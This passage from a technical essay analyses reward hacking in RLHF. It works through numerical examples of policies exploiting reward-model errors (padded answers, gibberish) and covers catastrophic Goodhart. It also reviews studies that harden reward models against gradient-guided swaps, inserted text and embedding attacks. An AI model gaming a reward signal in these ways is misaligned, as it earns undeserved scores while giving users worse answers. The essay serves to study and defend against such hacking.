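where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(p\*(y)/p0(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is p\*. Liu and colleagues give the same formula as the starting point for methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a reward model.

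The normalizing number Z cancels when we compare two responses. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, states that the ratio of their probabilities under the best policy is their starting ratio times exp(difference in scores/β). One extra point of score makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others at β = 1, and 55 times as likely at β = 0.25. The formula depends on a response only through its score and starting probability, so undeserved points raise its probability exactly as much as deserved ones.

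Suppose that a starting model produces three kinds of response:

| Kind of response | Starting probability | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |
| Padded answers | 0.01 | 3 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 0.000000000001 | 10 | −1 |

The reward model overrates padding by 3 points and gibberish by 11. By any measure of adversarial robustness, the gibberish is the worse flaw. The formula gives these results:

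| Setting | Good | Padded | Gibberish | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 99% | 1% | almost 0 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| β = 1 | 93% | 7% | almost 0 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| β = 0.5 | 64% | 36% | 0.004% | 1.71 | 0.64 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.02% | 0.7% | 99% | 9.95 | −0.99 |
| β = 0.25, after hardening | 3% | 97% | almost 0 | 2.94 | 0.03 |

In the last row, adversarial training has found the gibberish and lowered its score to 0. The reward model now resists the attack completely, and the policy writes padded answers instead of gibberish. True reward is higher than without hardening, but still far below the starting model's 0.99. At β = 1 and β = 0.5, hardening would have changed almost nothing, because the policy hardly wrote any gibberish even without it.

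A bad response becomes as likely as the good ones when β falls to its score advantage divided by the natural logarithm of how many times rarer than them it was at the start. Padding has an advantage of 2 and starts 99 times rarer, so it reaches that point at β = 2/4.6 = 0.44. Gibberish has an advantage of 9 but starts about a trillion times rarer, so it gets there only at β = 9/27.6 = 0.33. As β falls, a small, common error can therefore become a problem before a large, rare one.

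Real gibberish can be far rarer than in this example. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran a gradient-guided search for text that scored highly under Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The highest-scoring text had a natural log probability of about −1,340 under the language model Llama 2-chat, or one chance in roughly 10^582. They calculated that a policy using this text for 1% of its responses would raise its average score by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35. By the rule above, the text would become competitive only at a β of about 0.002. An ordinary KL penalty therefore defends well against this kind of error, whether or not the reward model has been hardened.

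The formula describes the best possible policy, which training may never reach. An algorithm can reinforce only responses it samples. One of Tamber and colleagues' training runs scored about 330,000 responses. If 1% of the starting model's responses were padded, a run of that size would sample thousands of them early on, but it would almost certainly never sample a gibberish response with a one-in-a-trillion probability. The policy could still reach the gibberish through intermediate steps if slightly stranger responses scored slightly higher. But if everything in between scored badly, the rewards would not steer the policy toward the gibberish, however high the gibberish scored.

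Reward errors can also affect responses that are already common. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calculates this for an example with five possible outputs and a starting true reward of 0.31. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, optimization first raises the true reward to about 0.67, then lowers it to 0.40. True reward falls from the beginning if the proxy instead overrates a worthless output that makes up half of the starting model's outputs. Staying close to the starting model gives little protection in that case. An attack that searches for strange text might also miss the error, because the overrated response is the most common one.

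Distance from the starting model is thus a poor measure of how much hacking has occurred. In another of Wahi's examples, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.280 has a smaller gap between proxy and true reward than one with a divergence of 0.013. The first policy moved away from the overrated output, while the second moved toward it.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

A reward model's errors on rare responses barely affect its average accuracy, but training can make those responses most of the policy's output. In the example above, the mean squared error on the starting model's responses is 0.09, almost all of it from padding. Gibberish contributes about one part in a billion of that error, yet at β = 0.25 it makes up 99% of the policy's output.

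A reward can correlate with quality across the starting model's outputs and still rank the worst output first. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three outputs whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature and scores these outputs 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Because the third output is rare, reward and acceptability are positively correlated across the starting model's outputs, but strong enough optimization concentrates on the third.

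Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound that separates the two things at work. They define regret as how far a policy falls short of the best achievable result, counting both true reward and the KL penalty. Written with the penalty coefficient β, their bound is

regret ≤ (1/2β) × coverage factor × variance of the reward model's error

The variance is averaged over the distribution of labeled responses. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of a response's probability under a policy to its probability in that distribution, taken over the policy trained on the reward model, the policy trained on the true reward, and those in between. If the labeled responses come from the starting model, the coverage factor in the example is about a trillion at β = 0.25, so the bound guarantees nothing. The correction to gibberish lowers it to 97.

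The bound justifies adversarial training more clearly than smoothness does. Adding adversarial examples to the labeled data lowers the coverage factor if the examples are responses the policy will favor, because the labeled distribution then includes those responses. Adding scrambled text, for example, does not improve coverage of padded answers.

Dandapanthula and colleagues calculate how much the choice of examples can matter in a simple setting. There is one good output and many bad ones, the reward model overrates every bad output, and each label corrects only the labeled output's score. Suppose there are 1,000 bad outputs with a combined probability of 0.1% under the starting model. Each has a true reward of −1 but a score of 1, while the good output's true reward and score are both 0. The reward model's mean squared error is then only 0.004. By their theorem, even 1.8 million labels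 on the starting model's own outputs would probably leave enough errors uncorrected for strong optimization to concentrate on them. About 20,000 labels would very likely correct every error if the labeled outputs came from the envelope distribution, which takes the policy optimized against the current reward model and gives extra weight to its rarer outputs.

Those numbers depend on the rule that each label fixes only one output. A real reward model generalizes, so correcting one padded answer may lower the scores of thousands of other padded answers. It may also lower the scores of answers that need to be long. The theorem supports choosing adversarial examples by what a trained policy would write, but it doesn't show how far each correction spreads.

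*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that loose bounds alone don't explain this weakness. It constructs cases in which the reward model has a small average error on the starting model's responses, but any method that selects from a limited number of samples still has substantial regret. The minimum regret in those cases grows with the error and a measure of coverage.

Hardening a reward model can also strengthen the guarantee without improving the policy. Using a standard inequality, Wahi shows that the gap between proxy and true reward can grow by at most M√(KL/2) over its starting value, where M is the difference between the reward model's largest and smallest errors. In the three-response example, hardening reduces M from 11 to 3. At β = 1 the KL divergence is 0.077, so the limit falls from 2.16 to 0.59. But the policy's behavior doesn't change, and the gap grows by 0.18 both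 before and after hardening.

### When extreme scores defeat the KL penalty

In the example, a stronger KL penalty would have kept the policy away from gibberish. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus such an error, some policies can reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the true reward is light-tailed, it ends up no higher than at the start. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

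If the probability of an error above t is 1/t³, errors above one million have a probability of 10^−18. A policy could raise that to one response in 100,000 and leave everything else almost unchanged. Its average proxy reward would rise by at least 10, because each of those responses gains more than a million points. The KL divergence would be the new probability times the natural logarithm of the factor by which it increased, 0.00001 × 29.9, or about 0.0003. With exponentially distributed errors that average 1, the same gain of 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 7.6.

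*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which reacts more strongly to large increases in probability. The order-2 version averages the probability ratio between the policy and the starting model over the policy's responses, then takes the logarithm. In the example of million-point errors, it is about 18, while the KL divergence is 0.0003. The paper proves that a fixed limit on a Rényi divergence also limits the proxy reward, but the proof covers a class of heavy tails that thin out faster than the one in this example.

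The tail of the error distribution also affects best-of-n sampling. If the probability of an error above t falls off like exp(−t^θ), the largest of n errors grows in proportion to (log n)^(1/θ), so each additional sample adds more risk when the tail is heavier (smaller θ). With 1,000 samples, (log n)^(1/θ) is 2.6 for θ = 2, the rate for a bell curve, and 48 for θ = 0.5.

Open reward models don't seem to have tails this heavy. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. Scores for 30,000 random token sequences were harder to interpret but still consistent with light tails. A gradient-guided search found no text with a score high enough to make catastrophic Goodhart a practical concern. They note that they could not search the whole space, and that light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that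 the errors are light-tailed. Zhang, Huo and colleagues later obtained high scores for gibberish, which shows that stronger searches find more, but a score of 44, compared with 17 for a good answer, is still far below a million.

If error and true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty provably raises true reward without limit. Overoptimization should therefore not happen. Gao and colleagues did observe overoptimization in experiments, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that error and true reward are not independent.

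Kwa and colleagues give an example of how the theorem's result can fail when errors depend on quality. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. Responses of middling quality, between −1 and 1, have normally distributed errors with a variance of 4, and all other responses are scored perfectly. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. But as the score threshold rises, a growing share of the selected responses are middling ones with large positive errors, because these outnumber excellent responses at the same score. Kwa and colleagues say the average quality of the selected responses approaches 0, but it approaches 1, because the better middling responses need smaller errors to reach a given score. Either way, quality stops improving, whereas it would have risen without limit if the errors were independent of quality.

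Other results on tails are also mixed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarizes findings that optimization keeps helping when quality has a heavier tail than error, but stops helping and eventually does harm as the error's tail gets heavier. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and constructs a case where optimization lowers quality however light the error's tail is, and lowers it faster when the tail is lighter.

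Removing extreme scores is therefore a worthwhile but limited benefit of hardening. A bounded reward cannot produce catastrophic Goodhart, and developers can bound a reward without adversarial training. In the three-response example, capping all scores at 3 would have produced the same 97% of padded answers at β = 0.25 as training the reward model to recognize gibberish. If adversarial training only removes extreme scores, a cap achieves the same result with much less effort. To be worth more than a cap, adversarial training has to correct errors among responses with ordinary scores.

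### When to expect transfer

Hardening a reward model should reduce reward hacking when the attack finds errors that the policy would reach under the KL penalty and number of samples used. An attack that generates fluent whole responses, or starts from the policy's own, is more likely to find these errors than one that scrambles characters. The policy is more likely to reach rare text when the penalty is weaker and training is longer, so hardening against strange text should help most in long runs with little or no penalty and least in short runs with a strong one.

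The correction also has to spread to similar errors. Suppose padding comes in 100 equally common varieties, and adversarial training corrects 99 of them completely. At β = 0.25, with gibberish already corrected, the share of badly padded answers falls from 97% to 23%. More optimization reverses part of this improvement, and at β = 0.2 the one remaining variety accounts for 69% of responses. Removing 99 varieties halves the β at which padded answers become as common as good ones, from 0.44 to 0.22. Halving the score advantage of all 100 varieties, from 2 points to 1, has the same effect on that threshold. A modest correction that generalizes can therefore help as much as fixing nearly every variety separately.

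Hardening must not lower the scores of good responses. If it cut them from 1 to 0.5 and left padding at 3, the policy would produce padding as often as good answers at β = 0.54 instead of 0.44, so hacking would begin under a stronger penalty. A reward model that has learned to ignore small edits could lower the scores of good answers whose quality depends on a single word. Measuring its accuracy on ordinary pairs, as well as its attack success rate, would catch some of this damage.

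Some reward errors matter even though they would not count as successful attacks. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyzes a bad response that the reward model correctly scores below the best response but still scores above the policy's current average. The policy may move toward this response early in training and stall there, which slows the rise in true reward. Hardening the reward model only against reversed rankings could leave this response's score unchanged.

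The preference labels must also be correct about the feature the policy exploits, because adversarial training on labels that favor flattery will preserve that bias.

Hacking can fall without the hardened reward model ranking responses any better. If hardening only halves every score, the formula gives the same policy as keeping the original scores and doubling β. In the three-response example, a run at β = 0.5 would then produce 7% padded answers instead of 36%, although the reward model would still rank padding above good answers and gibberish above both.

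## Training reward models against small edits and inserted text

Tamber and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether hardening a reward model against standard text attacks also helps when a policy is trained on it. They broke ordinary reward models, trained new ones to withstand the same attacks, attacked the new models, and trained Llama policies on some of them. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) had already used attacks of this kind, making reward models misrank responses with small word changes that preserved meaning.

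The ordinary and hardened reward models were trained on the same preference pairs, but the loss for the hardened models had extra terms. The pairs came from HelpSteer3, which is a collection of human judgments, and from a public Skywork set of about 80,000 pairs.

### How the attacks enter the loss

One of the extra terms leaves the words unchanged and shifts their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model turns tokens into before processing them. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the small shift that raises the loss the most. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings, moves them a little in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls them back if they have gone further than a set distance ε. After one or more such steps, the reward model trains on the shifted embeddings, so it has to learn to rank the pair correctly despite the shift.

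In a simplified example, a token has the embedding (0.20, −0.10) and the gradient of the loss is (3, −4), which has length 5. With ε at 0.01 and distance measured in a straight line, the worst shift is 0.01 × (3, −4)/5 = (0.006, −0.008), which raises the loss by about 0.05. The new embedding, (0.206, −0.108), doesn't match any word. Because it doesn't have to, the method needs no vocabulary search and takes little compute, but it also trains on inputs that no policy could write. For the 3-billion-parameter reward models, Tamber and colleagues set ε between about 0.00003 and 0.0005.

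The other three terms use text altered in the same ways as in the attacks: crude edits, gradient-guided swaps and insertions of unrelated sentences.

A gradient-guided swap chooses replacement tokens by estimating how much each one would change the score. If replacing one token with another changes the embedding by (0.3, 0.2), and the gradient of the score is (2, 1), the predicted rise is 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. A single gradient calculation is enough to rank every possible replacement. The prediction is rough because swapping a whole token changes the embedding by more than the small amounts for which gradients are accurate.

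For altered text, the training adds a squared hinge penalty on any rise in score:

w · max(0, r(x, altered response) − r(x, original response))²

The weight w sets the strength of the training. In the South African example, the wrong answer "Jacob Zuma" scored 0.4 and the correct answer 1.2. Three crude edits of the wrong answer, with invented scores, would give these penalties:

| Edited answer | Score | Rise | Penalty at w = 0.5 | Penalty at w = 32 |
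|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacb Zuma | 0.3 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Jacob Zuma Zuma | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1.28 |
| Jacob Jacob Zuma | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 32 |

These two weights are the medium and strong settings for crude edits on the 3-billion-parameter reward model. The ordinary preference loss on this pair is 0.37. The penalty for a rise of 0.2 is much smaller than that loss at the medium weight, but larger than it at the strong weight. The penalty squares the rise, so a rise five times as large makes the penalty 25 times as large.

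"Jacob Zuma Zuma" incurs a penalty even though its score of 0.6 is still well below the correct answer's. A search attack usually reverses a ranking by accumulating many small score increases, so it makes sense to penalize the small ones.

The penalty applies only to edits that raise a score, so the reward model can still lower the score of a correct sentence after someone inserts "not". This is a problem when an edit turns a wrong answer into a right one, because the score should then rise. Random typos almost never correct an answer, though a well-chosen token might.

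Any reward that the original and altered responses both receive for a shared feature cancels out of the penalty. If a reward model gives every long answer two undeserved points, both versions of a long answer get them, and the penalty stays the same. Any effect this training has on a policy's tendency to produce long or flattering answers is therefore indirect.

### Which attacks the training stops

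Tamber and colleagues trained reward models with each term separately and with all four together. They also tried a fifth term based on paraphrases, but left it out of the combination because it added so little robustness. These are the attack success rates for the 3-billion-parameter reward models at medium strength:

| Trained against | Crude edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Fluent swaps | Insertions |
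|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Crude edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Embedding shifts | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Insertions | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| All four except paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

The combination did best or tied for best on three of the four attacks. It also raised the average number of steps the edit attacks needed, from 98 to 276 for crude edits and from 94 to 272 for gradient-guided swaps.

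However, the combined reward model had been trained on those three attacks, and fluent swaps were the only attack in the table it had not been trained on. Their success rate fell by 2.3 percentage points, and the average attack took 83 steps instead of 49. Some of the successful swaps may have actually improved the text, but fluent swaps produce the text closest to what a policy writes, and the training protected least against them.

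Stronger training against one attack tended to help against similar ones. Tamber and colleagues trained each kind of reward model at three strengths and calculated the rank correlation between strength and the number of edits an attack needed. A correlation of 1 means attacks always needed more edits after stronger training, and 0 means there was no consistent relation. For training on gradient-guided swaps, the correlation was 0.87 under the same attack, 0.91 under crude edits and 0.72 under fluent swaps. For training on embedding shifts, the correlations were only 0.35, 0.40 and 0.17.

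The correlation of 0.72 shows fairly steady improvement, but not a large one. The strongest training on gradient-guided swaps cut the success rate of fluent swaps only to 89.7%.

Robustness to edits and robustness to insertions were more weakly connected. With embedding shifts, insertion attacks succeeded 3.97%, 1.99% and 4.01% of the time at the weak, medium and strong settings, compared with 2.33% without hardening, so two of the three settings made the reward model easier to fool with insertions. Training reward models on insertions had a correlation of 0.64 with robustness to crude edits, well above the correlation for embedding shifts. This may be specific to reward models, since the same correlation was −0.20 in rerankers, which reorder search results.

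Hardening the reward model reduced its accuracy only slightly. Averaged over two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and a set of human preferences called PPE, the ordinary reward model was right 63.3% of the time and the combined one 62.9%. Every method in the table also lowered the loss on held-out preference pairs, from 0.184 to between 0.171 and 0.177. Paraphrase training gave the lowest loss, though it had barely improved robustness. Adding altered text to the training data can therefore help a reward model fit preferences without making it much harder to attack, which makes the policy experiments harder to interpret.

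### Training policies on the combined reward models

For the policy experiments, Tamber and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with reward models of its own size. They trained each policy with an ordinary reward model, a combined one at medium strength or a combined one at high strength, and set the KL coefficient β to 0.01 or 0.02. Each run made one pass through the prompts. The algorithm compared each response's score with the average for its prompt and made the higher-scoring responses more likely.

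The explanation can't be that hardening shrank all the scores, which would normally act like a larger β. The algorithm divided the score differences by their spread across the batch before each update, so halving every score would have left the training unchanged.

Policies trained on the combined reward models tended to drift less from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence per token. The ordinary reward model produced the most drift and the high-strength one the least. Tamber and colleagues take this as a sign of less reward hacking. But drift is a poor measure of hacking, and the per-token figure also depends on response length, since doubling the length halves the figure if total divergence stays the same.

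They also used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge the 8-billion-parameter policies. It compared pairs of responses to 1,774 prompts from the WildBench and Arena-Hard benchmarks, with each pair shown in both orders. Scores ranged from −2 to +2, where 0 meant the responses were equally good and 1 meant a slight preference.

| Reward model used | β | Score against the model before RLHF | Score against the ordinary reward model's policy |
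|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | +0.29 | – |
| Ordinary | 0.02 | +0.21 | – |
| Combined, medium | 0.01 | +0.34 | +0.07 |
| Combined, medium | 0.02 | +0.32 | +0.10 |
| Combined, high | 0.01 | +0.34 | +0.07 |
| Combined, high | 0.02 | +0.32 | +0.10 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, but the ones in the last column are small. An average of +0.10 is a tenth of the way from "equally good" to "slightly better". Excluding ties, the policies trained on hardened reward models won 52% to 54% of the comparisons. The differences look larger relative to the gain from RLHF itself. At β = 0.02, training with the ordinary reward model improved on the starting model by 0.21, and training with the combined ones improved on it by 0.32.

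### Does robustness explain the better policies?

Tamber and colleagues describe the results as "consistent with reduced reward hacking" in the discussion, but make the stronger claim in the abstract that the hardened reward models mitigate reward hacking.

Tamber and colleagues' experiment had no gold reward. Their judge compared trained policies, which can show which policy is better but not whether either was overoptimized. Bukharin and colleagues had a gold reward in their synthetic experiments, where a 70-billion-parameter reward model defined true quality by relabeling the preference data.

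The scores in the table suggest that the ordinary policies were not yet well into overoptimization. If they had been, loosening the KL penalty should have made them worse. Instead, the policy trained at β = 0.01 beat the starting model by 0.29, and the more restrained one by 0.21. A policy can exploit some errors while improving overall, so hacking may still have held these policies back. But the runs don't show the collapse in quality that hardening is supposed to prevent.

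Hardening the reward model against strange text gave a measured advantage of +0.07 at the weaker β penalty and +0.10 at the stronger one. This does not match expectations either, since hardening should help most when the penalty is weak, though the 0.03 difference may well be noise.

The same results do count against one skeptical explanation, that hardening only held the policies back. Holding back the ordinary policy with a larger β lowered its judged quality, whereas the hardened reward models produced both less drift and higher quality. The policies they trained at β = 0.02 scored slightly better against the starting model than the ordinary policy did at β = 0.01. Whatever the reason, the hardened reward models appear to have provided a better training signal.

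Better fit to human preferences is one possible reason. Among the 8-billion-parameter reward models, the medium-strength one had both the lowest held-out loss and the highest accuracy:

| Reward model (8 billion parameters) | Held-out loss | RewardBench 2 | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.157 | 70.3% | 63.4% |
| Combined, medium | 0.154 | 71.4% | 64.2% |
| Combined, high | 0.158 | 70.3% | 63.9% |

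Policies trained against the medium-strength model might have improved because that reward model was slightly more accurate on ordinary text, rather than because it was more robust. Tamber and colleagues address this possibility with the high-strength model, which had a worse held-out loss than the ordinary model, yet policies trained against it were still better. They conclude that robustness has benefits beyond gains on static measures.

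This is the paper's best argument for transfer to training, though it is weaker than the word "worse" suggests. The losses differ by 0.001, and the high-strength model was equally accurate on RewardBench 2 and half a point more accurate on PPE, so it is fairer to call the two reward models equal on ordinary text. One would still expect equal accuracy and a better policy if robustness matters. But one would expect the same result if the extra training had, for reasons largely unrelated to typos or inserted advertisements, made the reward model more accurate on the policy's own responses, which neither benchmark contains.

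The judge found no significant difference between the medium-strength and high-strength policies. The medium-strength policy was ahead by 0.04 at β = 0.01, and the high-strength policy by 0.02 at β = 0.02. If robustness were what improved the policies, more of it should improve them further, at least up to a point. Perhaps the benefit had already leveled off at medium strength, or the high-strength model's slightly poorer fit cancelled any further gain. Drift did keep falling as the training got stronger, so the reward models were affecting the policies differently, even though the judge's quality ratings didn't reflect it.

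It is also unclear which of the four terms improved the policy, because the policy experiments used only the combination. Paraphrase training would have been a useful control, because at 3 billion parameters it gave the best fit to held-out preferences but added almost no robustness. If a policy trained with the resulting reward model had improved just as much, better fit would be a likelier explanation than robustness.

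Training a reward model against token swaps could plausibly reduce some habits of a fluent policy, such as ChatGPT's overuse of "goblin". Gradient-guided swaps target tokens that raise the score merely by being present, and the hinge penalty reduces how much those tokens add. The hardened reward model might therefore reward a policy less for overusing a favored word. Counting overused words in responses from policies trained with the ordinary and hardened reward models would be an easy test. The benefit is less obvious for padding, flattery or false confidence, which build up over whole sentences.

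### Evidence from speech and from safety training

The closest parallel to training on embedding shifts comes from work on emotional speech. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a text-to-speech system to sound angry, happy, sad, surprised or fearful. Their reward model classified the emotion in each recording. With an ordinary reward model, the system learned to add mouth clicks and harsh consonants that raised the score but sounded bad.

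Training passed the reward model's gradient back into the speech system instead of using only its scores. This is unusually direct access to a reward model, and it is close to what a gradient-guided attacker does, so hardening against gradient-based attacks should be most likely to help in this setting.

Wang and colleagues hardened the reward model with a single worst-case step in its internal embeddings, using the formula from the numerical example above with ε = 0.5. They combined this with two other changes. Label smoothing replaces a label such as "100% happy" with a slightly less certain one, and mixup blends pieces of two recordings and their labels. Twenty native Mandarin speakers then rated the results from 1 to 5:

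| Training | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Fine-tuning on emotional speech | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| Ordinary reward model | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| Hardened reward model | 3.78 | 3.81 |

Training with the ordinary reward model made the speech more emotional but slightly less natural than it was at the start. This fits the description of reward hacking better than anything in Tamber and colleagues' judge scores. With the hardened reward model, the speech did not become less natural. Human ratings are also more trustworthy than a language model's, but the listeners rated only 50 sentences, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two reward models overlap slightly on both scales.

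The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the embedding shifts, because Wang and colleagues used only the full combination of three changes in policy training. They added the changes one at a time only when testing the reward model's accuracy at recognizing emotions. The embedding shifts, added last, raised accuracy on one dataset from 52.7% to 54.8% and lowered it on the other two, from 69.1% to 68.0% and from 82.3% to 81.7%. Mixup made a bigger difference overall. They measured robustness as accuracy on unfamiliar recordings and reported no attack success rate, so the experiment gives stronger evidence linking better speech to a better-regularized reward model than to one that is harder to attack.

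Tamber and colleagues measured most of their attack success rates on 3-billion-parameter reward models, but the policies their judge compared were trained with 8-billion-parameter ones. They reused the training strengths from the smaller models without retuning them. The larger reward models probably became more robust too, but the results from the smaller models can't establish by how much, because the same paper found that robustness does not change predictably with size.

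Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, tested the same kind of reward model, based on Mistral 7B, in both ways, but did not train it on typos or insertions. They used the reward model's scores to steer a language model, as it generated text, toward fluent responses that the reward model was likely to misjudge. They then added the responses it did misjudge to the training data, which increased one dataset from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs.

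They then tested the reward model on responses with misspelled or capitalized harmful words, repeated phrases and padding. On average, these changes reduced its accuracy less than the ordinary reward model's, although it did slightly worse on capitalization. Training against fluent failures had also made the model more robust to surface edits, whereas Tamber and colleagues' combined training did little in the other direction, from surface edits to fluent failures. Accuracy on unaltered pairs dropped from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

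Gemini judged policies trained on the new reward model to be about as readable as before and slightly less harmful. The same held for best-of-16 sampling. Pathmanathan and Huang mostly present this as evidence that hardening does no damage, which is the right emphasis. They stopped the reinforcement learning runs early, and sixteen samples is a small amount of optimization, so neither test could show whether the hardened reward model would resist reward hacking for longer.

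As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a repeat of the policy experiment in Tamber and colleagues' ICML paper. Even a repeat with the same design would be useful, because the significance tests account for variation between prompts but not between training runs. All four comparisons with the ordinary reward model also involve the same two ordinary policies. If those two runs happened to go badly, every hardened policy would look better than it should. Tamber and colleagues have released their code and models, and one 8-billion-parameter policy run took them about 36 hours on four L40S graphics cards, so a university laboratory could afford several repeats.

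## Training reward models to ignore wording and irrelevant features

Tamber and colleagues gained little robustness from paraphrase training. Wu and colleagues, who built reWordBench, had already tried a version of this training and measured its effect on a language model's responses.

Invariance training aims to keep a reward model's score the same when only irrelevant features of a response change. Unlike Tamber and colleagues' hinge penalty, it penalizes score changes in both directions. It also doesn't need an attacker, because the altered text can come from ordinary rewrites.

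### Tying each score to a paraphrase's

Wu and colleagues used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rated responses one at a time. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase every response y, and trained a reward model to minimize

(r(y) − s)² + a · (r(y) − r(paraphrase))²

where s is the human rating and a sets the strength of the penalty, normally 10. Suppose people rated a response 3, and the reward model gives it 3.2 and its paraphrase 2.6. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 10 × 0.36 = 3.6, so nearly all of the loss comes from the disagreement between the two scores. If the reward model gave both versions a 2, it would be a full point off on each, but the loss would be only 1. At this strength, the training prefers a large consistent mistake to a small inconsistency.

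As a control, Wu and colleagues trained another reward model with the same paraphrases added as ordinary examples, each given the original's rating. Its loss would be 0.20 for scores of 3.2 and 2.6, but 2 if both scores were 2, so its training favors the unequal scores instead.

The next table gives accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs and on reWordBench's altered versions. Each arrow goes from the ordinary reward model's accuracy to that of the model trained with the penalty.

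| Category | Original text | Altered text | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

The drops in accuracy roughly halved in the two chat categories, but partly because accuracy on the original text fell. In Chat, 3.1 points of the 7.4-point improvement came from lower accuracy on the original pairs and 4.3 from higher accuracy on the altered ones. In Safety, the regularized reward model did worse on both, and its drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on the original pairs than on the altered ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that Safety accuracy fell because HelpSteer2 has no dedicated safety examples, but it has no dedicated code or mathematics examples either, and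 accuracy on altered Reasoning pairs improved. The control's drops were between those of the other two models in every category, so the penalty reduced the drops more than the extra data alone did.

Oddly, the training sometimes helped least with paraphrases themselves. The drop under paraphrasing went from 6.6 points to 6.4 in Chat Hard and grew from 4.9 to 5.5 in Reasoning. Under all the other changes, the drop fell from 17.1 to 8.9 in Chat Hard and from 21.9 to 16.6 in Reasoning. The training does generalize well, as Wu and colleagues emphasize, but if the reward model had learned to recognize when two texts mean the same thing, paraphrases should have benefited most. The penalty may instead have made the model less sensitive to text in general, which would also help explain the lost accuracy.

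Wu and colleagues tested whether the reward model was more useful by having it pick the best of 64 responses from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. They also fine-tuned that model on the picks. A language-model judge preferred the results to those obtained with the ordinary reward model in up to 59% of comparisons, and controlling for length did not change the overall result. The judge was the same Llama model that had written the paraphrases, so a different judge would have made the test more independent.

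They ran no reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 64 responses produces a policy whose KL divergence from the starting model is at most log 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses mostly teaches the model to imitate that policy. Neither test shows how the reward model would perform under the longer search of a full training run.

These gains, together with Tamber and colleagues' attack results, suggest that a reward model can pick better responses without becoming much harder to attack. The evidence is indirect because neither group tested its paraphrase-trained reward model both by attacking it with a search and by using it to improve a policy.

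### Borrowing responses from other prompts

Paraphrasing relies on a language model to change only the irrelevant features of a response. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, introduced a method that does not need a language model for this. They start from the problem that preference labels do not record why a response won. If longer responses were always better, no number of labels would show whether people preferred them for their length or their quality.

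The paper uses a causal graph in which a preference may depend both on how well each response serves the prompt and on artifacts such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. Artifacts depend only on the response, so a response moved to a different prompt keeps its artifacts but loses its relevance. Pairing prompts with responses written for other prompts should therefore separate the two influences.

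Each prompt is paired with its own two responses and with both responses from two other prompts, so it has two on-topic responses and four off-topic ones. Ranking each on-topic response above each off-topic one yields eight new pairs, and treating any two off-topic responses as tied yields six more. Length no longer predicts the winner across these new pairs. For the question about the South African president, even the wrong answer "Jacob Zuma" would beat a long, neatly formatted bread recipe, and the recipe would tie with a single line of travel advice.

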